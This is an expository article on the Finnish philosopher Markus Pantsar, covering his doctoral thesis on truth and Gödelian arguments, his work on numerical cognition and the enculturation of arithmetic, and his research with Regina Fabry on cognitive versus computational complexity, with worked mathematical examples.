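# Markus Pantsar: career and work in the philosophy of mathematics and artificial intelligence

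## Education, doctoral thesis and posts from Helsinki to Aachen

Markus Pantsar is a Finnish philosopher of mathematics and artificial intelligence who works at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. He took his doctorate at the University of Helsinki in 2009 with a thesis on truth and proof in logic. He then turned to the origins of arithmetical knowledge, and so to numerical cognition, a term for both the mental abilities that people and other animals use to deal with quantities and the scientific study of those abilities. Much of his recent work concerns artificial intelligence, especially in mathematics, where two kinds of software matter. Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn to predict text. Proof assistants, such as Lean, check each step of a proof written in a formal language.

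These interests overlap in time. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists papers of his from 2019 on the complexity of mathematical problem solving, when he was also writing about how people get from a rough sense of quantity to arithmetic. For 2025 it lists one paper on the Turing test and another on the origin of the concept of cardinality, the size of a collection. A question that Pantsar deliberately left open in his thesis leads fairly directly to what he did next, though the thesis looks remote from these interests.

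### The target of the thesis

In his doctoral thesis, *Truth, Proof and Gödelian Arguments* (2009), Pantsar argued that truth in mathematics is a substantial property, distinct from proof. Gabriel Sandu supervised the thesis. Jan Woleński and Sten Lindström were its pre-examiners, the outside scholars who read a Finnish thesis before its public defence.

The opposing view is deflationism about mathematical truth, which in the thesis means that to call a theorem true is only to say that it has a proof in a formal system. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof stated so exactly that a machine could check each step. Pantsar links deflationism to what he calls extreme formalism, the view that mathematics consists of formal systems that refer to nothing outside themselves. His main example is Hartry Field, whose book *Science Without Numbers* (1980) treats mathematical objects as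 fictions.

The two camps agree on nearly all sentences. Even a Platonist, who believes that numbers exist independently of us, finds out mathematical truths by proving them. Unsolved problems such as Goldbach's conjecture divide the camps only while they remain unsolved. A permanent difference between truth and proof requires a true sentence that the system in question can never prove, and Kurt Gödel's 1931 work appears to provide one.

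### From Gödel's sentence to Tarski's truth

Let T be a consistent formal system that contains arithmetic, for instance Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which T proves

$$G \leftrightarrow \neg \mathrm{Pr}_T(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$$

where Pr is a formula of arithmetic that expresses provability in T. In words, G holds exactly when T has no proof of G. Gödel showed that T indeed has no proof of G, so G looks true. But nobody has established its truth inside T, and "true" has so far no definition.

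Alfred Tarski supplied one with his scheme, which requires an equivalence for every sentence of the language under study, such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." Tarski also proved that a classical first-order language rich enough for arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate, because this would produce the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Expressing truth for T therefore requires a larger system T′, which adds to T a predicate Tr for "is a true sentence of T".

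Stewart Shapiro (1998) and Jeffrey Ketland (1999) worked out independently what happens then. In T′ one can show that the axioms of T are true and that its rules of proof lead from truths only to truths. It follows, by induction on the length of proofs, that everything T proves is true:

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Pr}_T(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Tr}(x))$$

T′ also proves that 0 = 1 is not true, and hence that T does not prove 0 = 1. This means T′ proves that T is consistent, which T itself cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Since T can prove that its own consistency implies G, T′ proves G.

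Shapiro used the result to argue against deflationism. If truth were an empty notion, adding it to a theory should be conservative, meaning that it should yield no new theorems about the theory's original subject matter, but adding Tarski's truth does yield one.

The derivation requires T′ to extend mathematical induction to formulas that contain Tr. Induction lets one conclude that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. Peano's axioms allow this only for properties that the language of arithmetic can express, and being true is not one of them. Without the extension, adding Tarski's clauses yields no new arithmetical theorems.

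### Field's replies

Field accepted the technical result but disputed the grounds for extending induction to the truth predicate. He argued that induction holds because each natural number has only finitely many predecessors, which is a fact about numbers and not about truth. If G follows only once induction covers the truth predicate, the new theorem is due to arithmetic, and truth can remain a device for generalising. Field's example is the remark that everything the Pope says is false, which covers statements the speaker has never heard.

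Pantsar objects that the comparison with the Pope is misleading, because a generalisation about someone's future remarks is a prediction and may fail, whereas mathematical induction is deductive and establishes every case. He argues that a theory of *arithmetical* truth may surely draw on arithmetic as well as on truth, and cites the logician Volker Halbach's remark that even the plain Tarskian equivalences depend on what numbers are like. He adds that Bertrand Russell defined the natural numbers as the things for which induction holds, so it would be odd to ban induction from the theory of truth about them. This makes the extension look natural, but it does not quite settle whether truth or arithmetic is responsible for the proof of G, since neither the arithmetic nor the truth clauses prove G alone. Field could accept the extended system and still describe the contribution of truth as purely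 expressive.

Field's second reply was that we know G is true only if we know T is consistent, which no one can prove within T. Pantsar accepts this but thinks it is a bigger problem for Field than for Shapiro. He argues that anyone who doubts that arithmetic is consistent has no more reason to reject 2 + 2 = 5 than to accept G. This argument is too quick, because a few of the axioms are enough to refute 2 + 2 = 5, and a sceptic could trust those while doubting the full strength of induction. But few people have that doubt, so it is reasonable for Pantsar to make consistency an explicit assumption, as he does.

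Pantsar discusses two other defences of deflationism more briefly. Jody Azzouni held that a deflationist theory of truth should not prove that all theorems are true, while Halbach suggested that deflationists do not need conservativeness. Pantsar objects that both replies protect deflationism by stipulation. Halbach's reply, at least, seems better than that, because if the purpose of a truth predicate is to let us generalise, it is not obvious why its generalisations should have no consequences.

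### Tennant's way round truth

The reply that most shaped the thesis came from Neil Tennant (2002), who is not a deflationist himself. He argued that one can reach G without any truth predicate. It is enough to add to T a soundness principle, which says of each sentence ψ that if T proves it, then ψ:

$$\mathrm{Pr}_T(\ulcorner \psi \urcorner) \rightarrow \psi$$

Tennant used a restricted version of this principle, but the general form shows how short the argument is. With G in place of ψ, the principle becomes "if T proves G, then G". But G is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove G. Assuming that T proves G therefore leads to a contradiction, so T does not prove G, and G follows. This reasoning does not use the word "true". The principle does add something to T, since T can prove it only for sentences that T already proves.

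Pantsar concedes that Gödel's theorem does not by itself make truth substantial, because Tennant's principle does the same job as a theory of truth. The remaining question is which addition to T is better justified. Ketland answered that he and Shapiro derive soundness from a theory of truth, while Tennant merely assumes it. Tennant replied that his assumption is weaker, because Tarski's theory has further consequences that his principle lacks.

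Pantsar replies by separating logical strength from epistemological strength. Suppose someone assumed that we learn each theorem of arithmetic by directly observing the physical world. The assumption would add nothing to what T proves, so it would have no logical strength, but it would be a very strong claim about human knowledge. We therefore cannot choose between truth and soundness by counting their consequences, and have to ask why anyone should believe either.

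### Why these axioms?

Tennant justified the soundness principle as an expression of trust in our arithmetic. Pantsar asks what that trust is based on, since one can add a soundness principle to any formal system, including one in which 2 + 2 = 3. Mathematicians use very few of the possible systems, and a philosophy of mathematics should be able to explain why they use those. Pantsar calls this the problem of theory choice and holds that an extreme formalist cannot solve it. If the systems refer to nothing, the choice among them is arbitrary, and it becomes a miracle that the chosen ones work so well in physics and in counting apples.

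He considers the criteria a formalist might offer. Consistency is too weak, because many consistent systems interest nobody, and too strong, because we cannot prove it for the systems we use. Appealing to convention doesn't explain how the conventions arose. Besides, calling theorems true is itself one of the oldest conventions in mathematics.

Field's own criterion was usefulness. He had reformulated Newtonian mechanics without numbers to show that calculus is convenient but adds no new physical consequences. Pantsar replies that calculus and Newtonian mechanics developed together, so their fit is no surprise, and that a different mathematics would have led Newton to a different physics. He adds that if some theories are still more useful than others, something must make them so, and he sees no reason not to use the word "truth" here.

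This is the central part of the thesis and also the part most open to objection. Tarski's truth predicate can be added to a bad system as easily as Tennant's principle can. Pantsar admits this in a footnote, where he says that the criterion for choosing axioms lies outside Tarski's theory, which is only compatible with there being one. The asymmetry between the two additions must therefore come from something other than the formal work.

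The argument is also directed at a position that hardly anyone holds in full. Pantsar quotes passages in which Field allows empirical reasons for preferring some mathematics, and in which he finds it much less plausible to deny objectivity to elementary number theory than to set theory. Neither view fits extreme formalism well. Elsewhere in the thesis, Pantsar remarks that a formalist strict enough to refuse all informal talk about mathematics does not exist. The argument is strong against extreme formalism, but it works against Field only if "something makes this theory useful" already amounts to "this theory refers to something", and a fictionalist will want to distinguish the two claims.

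### Pre-formal mathematics

Pantsar uses the term "pre-formal mathematics" for the informal mathematical thinking that comes before formal systems and guides the choice of them. He prefers it to the usual "informal mathematics" because it indicates that this thinking develops first. Giuseppe Peano's axioms date from 1889, millennia after people began to use arithmetic, and mathematicians designed them to fit what people already took numbers to be.

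Individuals learn in the same order. A child sees round shapes in picture books and hears the word "circle". Later she learns that a circle consists of all the points at a fixed distance from a given point, which explains why a compass draws one. She learns to write the circle as an equation and handle it by algebra last, if at all. Most people likewise learn from a drawing on a blackboard that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Pantsar insists that they know this even though they haven't proved it from axioms. Trained mathematicians still think this way. He cites Jacques Hadamard's book on mathematical invention, which collects mathematicians' accounts of the images and half-conscious steps that precede a written proof.

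The resulting picture has three levels. Formal systems must fit pre-formal ideas, and those ideas must fit whatever mathematics is ultimately about. Proof belongs to the formal level and truth to the pre-formal one, and Tarski's scheme describes how the two connect. On this view, Pantsar claims, adding Tarski's truth to arithmetic introduces nothing new, because people who do arithmetic had the notion of truth before they had the axioms. He therefore prefers Tarski's truth to Tennant's principle.

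Hardly anyone will deny that pre-formal thinking exists, but a deflationist will deny that it bears on what mathematical truth *is*. Pantsar's evidence on that point is mostly how people talk about and teach mathematics. Someone who accepts the Gödel sentence G simply because they trust arithmetic seems to fit Tennant's description about as well as Tarski's, and the thesis has no psychological theory to decide between the two descriptions. Pantsar acknowledged that a full account of pre-formal thinking would need such a theory, but he found none convincing enough to build on. He also left open what pre-formal ideas refer to.

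He did answer one technical objection. Everything above assumes classical first-order logic, but Jaakko Hintikka had claimed that independence-friendly logic, which he developed with Pantsar's supervisor, Sandu, allows a language to contain its own truth predicate. If so, there would be no need to step outside T. Pantsar agrees that the predicate exists but argues that a speaker confined to that language could never recognise it as a truth predicate.

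### Posts, grants and editorial work

The University of Helsinki funded Pantsar's doctoral work, and he stayed there afterwards. He then turned to the missing psychology. The subtitle of his Finnish conference paper *Missä vaiheessa matemaattinen ymmärrys syntyy* ("At what stage does mathematical understanding arise"; Pantsar 2012) describes a move towards an empirically sound philosophy of mathematics. In 2013–2014 he was a visiting researcher at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, part of Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch, a Swiss philosophy portal, lists his first long paper on the epistemology of arithmetic as published in *Synthese* in 2014.

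The University of Helsinki gave Pantsar the title of docent in 2017. This Finnish title, similar to the German habilitation, recognises the ability to research and teach independently but carries no salary. He was supported at least partly by grants. The profile that RWTH Aachen published for his later fellowship describes him as a senior grant researcher in theoretical philosophy at Helsinki, funded by the Finnish Cultural Foundation for a project on the cognitive foundations of arithmetic and geometry. He was still in that department on 23 September 2021, when he gave the lecture *Mathematical naturalism* (Pantsar, 2021), which is listed on Helsinki's research portal.

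A week later he was in Aachen, where he held a senior fellowship from October 2021 to September 2022 at the Käte Hamburger Kolleg, an RWTH research centre that hosts visiting scholars. His project, "Cognitive Complexity and Enculturated Artificial Intelligence", started from enculturation, the process by which learning cultural practices such as counting transforms basic biological abilities into new ones. If human intelligence depends on culture in this way, people who want to imitate it in a machine have to decide whose intelligence they mean. According to RWTH Aachen's description, the project also concerned how computational complexity, a measure of how the steps or memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, relates to how difficult a problem is for a human mind.

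Pantsar's link with Aachen continued after the fellowship. Pantsar (2024) published *Numerical Cognition and the Epistemology of Arithmetic* with Cambridge University Press in March 2024. In a review of the book, Giardino (2025) quotes his description of it as "the culmination of a long project" and dates the project's start to fifteen years earlier, around the time of his thesis. In May 2024, RWTH Aachen (2024) held a workshop to celebrate both the book and Gabriele Gramelsberger's Barwise Prize, an American Philosophical Association award for philosophy and computing.

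Pantsar also edited *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence: Optimistic and Pessimistic Views* with Gramelsberger, Frederik Stjernfelt and Alin Olteanu. Springer published the book in 2025, and it includes a chapter of his own on artificial mathematical intelligence. In September 2025 he invited papers, due by 1 February 2026, for a *Synthese* collection that he is editing with Stefan Buijsman and Giorgia Pozzi. The collection is about epistemic agency, the ability to form and revise beliefs and to share knowledge, and how it changes when people rely on AI systems whose workings they cannot inspect.

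## Where knowledge of arithmetic comes from

Pantsar's thesis traced formal mathematics back to informal thinking without explaining where that thinking comes from. In *An empirically feasible approach to the epistemology of arithmetic*, Pantsar (2014) offered an explanation for arithmetic. People build it on an ability to sort what they observe by quantity, which they already have as infants and share with many other animals. But nobody decided that 2 + 3 = 5 or tests it by experiment. If arithmetic grew out of animal abilities and human customs, why does it seem objective and independent of experience?

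*Objectivity in Mathematics, Without Mathematical Objects* (Pantsar 2021) makes "objective" more precise with three tests from the philosopher Crispin Wright. A subject is objective if it can contain truths that nobody can know, if at least one person in any disagreement about it has made an error, and if it helps explain things outside itself. Arithmetic appears to pass all three. Its passing the third is the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks mathematics is only convention. For example, some cicadas spend 13 or 17 years as nymphs, and the best explanation is that these numbers are prime. A 17-year cicada meets an insect with a 4-year cycle only every 68 years, whereas a 16-year cicada would meet it every time it emerged.

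### Numbers that exist without us

Platonism explains all this directly, since it takes numbers to exist independently of us. W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument for it. He argued that we cannot separate the mathematical parts of our best scientific theories from the rest, so anyone who accepts the cicadas in the explanation should accept the prime numbers too. Paul Benacerraf raised the standard objection that physical creatures seem to have no way of learning about objects that have no effects on anything.

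The philosopher Øystein Linnebo answers that numbers are "thin" objects, whose existence requires very little of the world. The number of cups equals the number of saucers if and only if the cups and saucers pair off with none left over. A number need only be what the number words in such statements refer to, so anyone who can pair cups with saucers has all the access to numbers they need. Agustín Rayo defends a similar view, on which there is no difference between the number of dinosaurs being zero and there being no dinosaurs.

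Pantsar objects that Quine gives numbers and insects the same standing without explaining how they are connected. Against Linnebo and Rayo, he asks why people adopt the pairing principle. If it is a convention, its usefulness in science looks like luck, and if it is more than a convention, its basis needs an explanation. Pantsar pursues the same question in *On What Ground Do Thin Objects Exist?* by looking for the cognitive foundation of number concepts.

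This is a good question about how we came to have the concept of number, but a platonist can leave it to psychologists and still hold that numbers exist. Pantsar's further argument against Rayo seems weaker. He claims that the truth conditions of 1 + 1 = 2 would not be trivial in a world where nobody had number concepts, because understanding the sum would require new concepts. But the sum's truth conditions are separate from what people need in order to understand it.

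### What infants can do

Nativists hold that number concepts are largely inborn. Their theory needs no abstract objects, so Benacerraf's problem does not arise. It also explains why the Chinese, the Maya and the Greeks independently developed arithmetic and got the same results, and why adults everywhere use much the same brain regions for it. Jerry Fodor added the general argument that learning could not give us concepts richer than the ones we start with.

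The most famous evidence is an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Five-month-old infants watched as one doll and then another went behind a screen. Wynn secretly removed one of the dolls, then showed the infants what was left. They looked longer at this "1 + 1 = 1" outcome than at the expected two dolls, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise. Other researchers have replicated the result, and most accept that infants respond to the number of objects rather than, for instance, their visible surface area. Wynn concluded that infants calculate and have true numerical concepts.

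Pantsar accepts the finding but not the conclusion. The infants need only keep track of one small quantity and notice when it no longer matches what they see. They could do this with a separate mental record for each doll, with no record standing for the number two. A nativist could answer that going from one record to two when the second doll appears *is* simple addition, and the looking times cannot show whether this is right. Other infant data fit Pantsar's reading better. Sara Cordes and Elizabeth Brannon (2009) found that infants can tell a small collection from a large one only when the large one is four times the size. They therefore fail to distinguish 2 objects from 6, which would be odd if they had the concepts of 2 and 6.

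Pantsar attributes to infants two abilities that most researchers recognise. Subitizing is seeing at once how many objects there are, without counting, and it works only for up to three or four objects. Estimation has no upper limit but becomes less accurate as quantities grow. Many animals have both abilities. New Zealand robins can tell one, two, three and four objects apart, but they reliably distinguish quantities above four only when one is at least twice the other.

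Pantsar calls these abilities proto-arithmetic. In *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* (2019), he reserves "arithmetic" for a sufficiently rich system of explicit number words or symbols that proceeds in equal, separate steps and has rules for operations such as addition. A system of strokes, with N for one, NN for two and so on, can qualify, but a language with words for only the first few quantities does not. He also uses "number" only for arithmetic and "numerosity" for the quantities that infants and animals handle.

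This distinction lets Pantsar accept that evolution gave us proto-arithmetic while denying that it gave us arithmetic. The oldest known systems of number symbols date from about 5,000 years ago, which is too recent for a part of the brain to have evolved for using them. This argument counts against an inborn module for arithmetic, but not against the more modest claim, which Pantsar accepts, that we have an inborn sense of numerosity.

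### Minds without representations

Radical enactivists attribute even less to infants than Pantsar does. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that basic minds, those not yet shaped by culture, contain no mental representations. An animal's internal states can vary reliably with its surroundings, as a tree's rings vary with its age, and can guide behaviour without being true or false of anything. Hutto and Myin argue that we can explain basic behaviour just as well without representations, and that reliable variation alone cannot amount to meaning. They think content requires language and the practice of making true and false statements. Max Jones, Karim Zahidi and Hutto apply the idea to the number sense. They agree that we perceive number directly, but think that radical enactivism explains the evidence better than inner representations do.

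Radical enactivists hold that basic minds have no representational content, and the hard part of their view is explaining how such minds acquire it. A child can see, hear and touch cats before she learns the word "cat", but she cannot do this with numbers. Pantsar (2023), in *On Radical Enactivist Accounts of Arithmetical Cognition*, concludes that a radical enactivist account of arithmetic is possible, though he does not hold the view. Whether it fits the infant data depends on how strictly representation is defined, and enculturation could explain how basic minds acquire number concepts.

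Pantsar is less sympathetic to Hutto's view of mathematical truth. Hutto argued that arithmetic could not be objective if it rested on proto-arithmetical abilities, so he combined his theory of mind with realism about mathematics. Pantsar replies that realism fits badly with a theory that explains thought by interactions between organisms and their surroundings, and that enculturation can explain the objectivity of arithmetic without realism.

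### How culture turns quantities into numbers

Pantsar takes the concept of enculturation from the philosopher Richard Menary, who published his account of mathematical cognition in 2015. Learning changes the brain and can give old neural circuits new uses. Children learn to read, for example, using circuits that evolved for other functions. In arithmetic, a region called the intraparietal sulcus is active both when people estimate quantities and when they calculate, which suggests that arithmetic reuses circuits for estimation. Pantsar admits that this evidence is not conclusive, and that we cannot yet rule out that most people learn arithmetic independently of their proto-arithmetical abilities. He thinks this is unlikely, because a brain that already has a system for quantities would hardly develop another from scratch.

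Pantsar uses enculturation to describe how an individual learns arithmetic, and cumulative cultural evolution to explain where that arithmetic came from. In cumulative cultural evolution, each generation learns the knowledge and skills of the one before and makes small improvements to them. People kept tallies, with one stroke for each thing counted, before they had extensive systems of numerals. Some cultures then found ways to build ever larger numerals from a base, which was ten for some, twenty for the Maya and sixty for the Babylonians. As far as we know, only the Babylonians, Chinese, Indians and Maya came up with the rule that a symbol's position determines its value.

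In *Mathematical cognition and enculturation*, his introduction to a special issue of *Synthese*, Pantsar (2019) reports Jean-Charles Pelland's objection that enculturation is better at explaining how people pass on mathematical practices than how anyone invented them. Pantsar agrees that any such account has to address innovation. Cumulative cultural evolution helps explain later improvements, but not how the first person came to think of an exact quantity beyond four.

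Much of the evidence for the role of culture comes from peoples whose languages have few number words, such as the Mundurukú of the Amazon. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2008) asked Mundurukú participants to place quantities on a line with one dot at the left end and ten at the right. On average, they spread the small quantities out and crowded the large ones together. A logarithmic scale, on which the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 5 to 10, fits their answers best. Schooled adults in the West space such quantities evenly.

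The study suggests that people learn to space numbers evenly. But Rafael Núñez later pointed out that in 37% of the runs the participants used only the two ends of the line. Pantsar therefore concludes only that if people without arithmetic place quantities along a line, they do so logarithmically. The experiment does not show how the brain stores quantities. It also does not show that the lack of number words causes the difference between the Mundurukú and Western participants, who also differ in schooling and much else. An inborn difference is unlikely, because bilingual Mundurukú speakers have learned to count. Children of the Pirahã, another Amazonian people with hardly any number words, also learn arithmetic when they grow up in outside cultures.

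### From "four" to all the numbers

From about the age of two, children learn to recite number words without knowing what they mean. A child may say "one, two, three, four" perfectly but hand over a random handful when asked for four buttons. She learns to give one button on request, then two, then three, then four. She then grasps, usually by the age of four, that the last word of *any* count tells her how many things there are, rather than learning "five" the same way she learned the earlier numbers.

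The psychologist Susan Carey has the most influential theory of this leap. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), she calls the process "Quinian bootstrapping" and argues, against Fodor, that it yields concepts more powerful than those it starts from. In her account, children first learn the number words as placeholders without meaning. A child also keeps a temporary mental record of each object she attends to, up to about four. She comes to apply "two" to any collection that matches one-to-one with a stored model of two records. The child then notices that each next number word goes with one more object, and generalises this pattern.

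Fodor's supporters reply that the child must already have the idea of "one more" to notice this. Jacob Beck (2017) defended Carey by arguing that the pairing is built into the way the child's mind handles the records, much as a rule of inference governs a proof without being one of its premises. On his account, she learns the rest from counting games, so she needs no prior concept of number.

A child who knows the words "one" to "four" has to work out how to go on from only three steps: one to two, two to three, and three to four. Lance Rips and colleagues asked why she shouldn't conclude that the words eventually start again, like the hours on a clock. This is called the deviant-interpretation challenge, and it arises because any finite list fits many rules. Beck set it aside because it applies to all learning from examples.

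Pantsar (2021), in *Bootstrapping of integer concepts*, agrees with Beck about the general puzzle but thinks that here it takes a stronger form. The child already has a second way of handling quantities, estimation, and it suggests a different continuation. On a logarithmic scale the distance between neighbouring quantities shrinks:

$$\ln 2 - \ln 1 \approx 0.69, \qquad \ln 5 - \ln 4 \approx 0.22, \qquad \ln 10 - \ln 9 \approx 0.11$$

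If her words followed this scale, a single word might cover several large quantities. "Five" could mean 5 or 6, and "six" could mean 7, 8 or 9. Everything she has learned up to "four" fits this system as well as it fits ours. Since estimation works for far more than four objects, where subitizing fails, Beck needs to explain why she does not rely on it to learn the number words after "four".

Pantsar first replies that both abilities play a role. Subitizing supplies the idea of exact, separate quantities, while through estimation the child learns that there are quantities beyond four and that they keep getting larger. This excludes the clock, since thirteen buttons look like more than one. But estimation also suggested the logarithmic system, so it cannot exclude that system. He therefore turns to culture, arguing that the child learns evenly spaced numbers because the adults around her teach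 them. If she touches six buttons in turn and says one word for each, she ends on "six", whereas the logarithmic system would require "five".

According to Carey's evidence, children take about six months after grasping counting to connect larger number words with estimated quantities, and until then they choose such words at random. This limits the role estimation can play here. Pantsar accepts this limit and gives estimation a more general role, as the source of the idea that quantities continue. His appeal to teaching deals well with the logarithmic rival. It does not solve the general puzzle, because every counting lesson stops at some number, but neither he nor Beck claims to solve it.

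### Objectivity without mathematical objects

On Pantsar's account, arithmetic looks objective because nearly everyone has the same proto-arithmetical abilities, whatever their language or customs, and these abilities partly determine what arithmetic can be like. He calls arithmetical knowledge "maximally intersubjective", meaning that people share its basis as widely as they share anything. Someone who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 is mistaken because the belief conflicts with what that person sees when looking at two pairs of objects. The Pirahã may have no way to express 2 + 3 = 5, but they would come to accept it if they developed arithmetic from their own proto-arithmetical abilities.

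This account allows two explanations of why arithmetic is useful in science. Helen De Cruz argues that the abilities evolved because the world really has a numerical structure for them to detect. *Knowledge of arithmetic* outlines a related realist view, on which our senses give us arithmetical concepts that accurately represent the independent world. Pantsar prefers a more cautious explanation, in the spirit of Kant. Our minds divide whatever we observe into separate objects, and both science and arithmetic start from observations divided this way. He claims only to show that we can explain arithmetical knowledge without platonism, not to refute it.

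This works best for small numbers. Subitizing can show that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, but neither ability is precise enough to settle whether 172 + 255 is 427 or 428. For that we rely on rules that people developed and taught, and Pantsar's account requires that those rules extend the small cases in a way that is not arbitrary. He accepts that convention plays a larger part further from the basics. His example is (−4) × (−4) = 16, which most people find just as objective as 4 × 4 = 16, though he thinks our shared abilities only partly determine it.

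### The 2024 book and its reviewers

*Numerical Cognition and the Epistemology of Arithmetic* brings these arguments together. It covers how individuals develop arithmetic, then its evolution and cultural history, and finally its philosophical status. On this account, numbers are social constructs. People count, and come to talk about the end product of counting as if it were an object. In the book's seventh chapter, *Conventionalism and Inter-subjectivity*, Pantsar (2024) argues that numbers are still not arbitrary, because evolved abilities constrain them. Arithmetic remains a priori, but only "contextually", meaning that we know it independently of experience within a framework that our cognitive abilities set.

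Giardino's review of the book in the *Journal of Numerical Cognition* was almost entirely favourable. She especially valued its consistent terminology, which she thinks could help philosophers and psychologists understand each other. Her reservations are mild. Much of the material had appeared in Pantsar's articles, though she finds that the book makes it a coherent whole. She also notes that there are too few data to reconstruct how number words, symbols and concepts developed together, and Pantsar's arguments cannot make up for that. She would have liked more on other fields of mathematics, which Pantsar had begun to address in a 2022 article on geometry.

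Eric Snyder (2025) was more critical in *Markus Pantsar. Numerical Cognition and the Epistemology of Arithmetic*, published in *Philosophia Mathematica*, and identified three potential weaknesses: the distinction between numerosities and numbers, the account of bootstrapping, and what constructivism implies about arithmetical truth. Samuels and Snyder (2023), in *Number Concepts*, defend a rival view, a form of pluralism about number concepts.

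Pantsar would reply to the first point that without the distinction we mistakenly attribute arithmetic to infants, as Wynn did. But the distinction also requires that infants and animals respond to numerosity. Buijsman points out that several scientists defend a well-supported alternative, on which the estimation system represents quantities and not numbers, and that a theory like Pantsar's has to rule this out. Pantsar explains bootstrapping by a combination of subitizing, estimation and teaching. His account is more complete than Carey's and Beck's, but it doesn't explain how the first count list was invented.

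The most serious worry is about truth. If people constructed the numbers, it is unclear whether two rocks and three rocks made five before anyone existed to count them. Pantsar had earlier proposed that arithmetic is necessary in the sense that it holds in all possible worlds with sufficiently developed organisms, and the book keeps a version of this restriction. On this view, any creatures with abilities like ours would agree with us about the rocks. A platonist will answer that there would have been five rocks even if no such creatures had ever existed.

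## Work with Regina Fabry on problem solving and chatbot mistakes

Pantsar holds that people owe arithmetic to both culture and evolution, so how they solve problems should depend on their training. He developed this idea with Regina Fabry, a philosopher at Macquarie University in Australia who works on enculturation and has published a commentary on Menary's account of it. In *Cognitive innovation, cumulative cultural evolution, and enculturation*, Fabry (2017) had argued that such training also enables people to invent new tools, and traced calculation from number symbols to the first digital computers.

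Fabry and Pantsar have written two papers together. In the first, they warn against describing people as if they were efficient computers, and in the second, against describing chatbots as if they had minds.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. For a pocket calculator, the computational level covers what it computes and why (given 3 + 2, it should return 5). The algorithmic level covers the steps it follows to get the answer, and the implementational level covers the electrical signals that carry out those steps. Marr thought cognitive science should concentrate on the computational level, because an algorithm is easier to understand once we know what problem it solves. He compared this to Noam Chomsky's decision to study linguistic competence, an ideal speaker's knowledge of a language,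 rather than performance, which includes the slips people make when they are tired or distracted.

In mathematics, where the mental task is to take a problem and return the right answer, this suggests that a cognitive scientist can use the problem's computational complexity as the complexity of the task. Computer scientists already use computational complexity to measure how hard problems are. They assess it for an optimal algorithm, one that no other method beats by more than a constant factor, running on an idealised computer called a Turing machine.

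In *Cognitive and Computational Complexity*, Pantsar (2019) makes a good case for this practice before criticising it. It often agrees with common sense. Finding the larger of two numbers takes one comparison and finding the largest of three takes two, and we can see without an experiment that 645 + 472 is harder than 27 + 38. The practice also ignores individual quirks, which is useful for studying people in general.

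The practice can also rule out some theories of the mind. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input size. Computer scientists treat these problems as efficiently solvable, so many cognitive scientists hold that only functions in P can model human abilities. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, seems to be a counterexample. Most computer scientists believe it lies outside P, yet people quickly find good routes. Iris van Rooij and colleagues answered that someone who finds a nearly shortest route has solved a different problem, and Pantsar agrees.

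He objects first that this limit excludes too little, since P still contains problems that no person could solve in practice. His deeper objection is that two people can reach the same output from the same input in very different ways. In his example, John sees a red sunrise, remembers a sailors' saying and stays ashore. Mary works out that the red light means clear sky in the east and clouds in the west, and that the wind will bring the clouds over. She also stays ashore, but her reasoning is more complex.

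Pantsar argues that if people generally solve a problem by a method that takes longer than the optimal one, the slower method reflects their competence and not just their performance. He calls a method "humanly optimal" if it works best for people with a particular training, whether or not a computer could do better. He accepts that the humanly optimal method is sometimes also the optimal one for a computer, as seems to be the case for adding whole numbers.

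### Diagrams and notation

Fabry and Pantsar (2019), in *A fresh look at research strategies in computational cognitive science*, which reached print in *Synthese* in 2021, illustrate the difference with a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss. His teacher told the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. In one version Gauss paired the first number with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on, which gives fifty pairs that each add up to 101. In another he wrote the numbers in a row, wrote them again backwards underneath, added each column and halved the total. Both layouts lead to the same formula:

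$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

A computer that has the formula needs only a few operations. Writing out the rows takes many more, but it lets a person see why the formula is right. The two layouts also have the same computational complexity, so that measure cannot capture any difference in how people use them.

The example compares rather different things, though. Complexity theory measures the resources needed to run a known method, whereas the rows are a way of finding or justifying one. Somebody who has learned the formula will presumably just use it. The story shows a real gap in the theory, which leaves out discovery, but it isn't good evidence that people *calculate* inefficiently.

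Their second example is a proof that

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

If you draw a square with sides of length 1 and shade half of it, then half of what remains, and so on, the shaded part gets as close as you like to the whole square. A formal proof reaches the same result by showing that the first n terms of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … fall short of 1 by exactly 1/2ⁿ, which drops below any chosen positive number once n is large enough. Philosophers disagree about whether the drawing is itself a proof. Fabry and Pantsar don't need to settle this, because on every view drawing can help people reach the result, while an optimal algorithm would leave it out.

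Pictures can also mislead. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … shrink towards zero too, so a similar drawing might suggest that this sum is finite, although it grows without limit. A diagram therefore helps only people who know how to read it, which partly supports the emphasis on training.

### Two ways to multiply

Multiplication makes for a fairer comparison, because the methods all calculate an answer. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products. The paper's own examples are 45 × 68, which takes four, and 832 × 593, which takes nine. Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that needs fewer. If a and b are the digits of the first number and c and d those of the second, then

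$$(10a+b)(10c+d) = 100ac + 10\,[(a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd] + bd$$

For 45 × 68, the three products are 4 × 6 = 24, 5 × 8 = 40 and 9 × 14 = 126. The middle part is 126 − 24 − 40 = 62, and the answer is 2,400 + 620 + 40 = 3,060. The saving grows as the numbers get longer. In an example that is not from the paper, multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 products by the school method and 9 by applying Karatsuba's trick twice. The count of nine is slightly idealised because sums such as 14 can have two digits. Schools nevertheless teach the method that needs more products.

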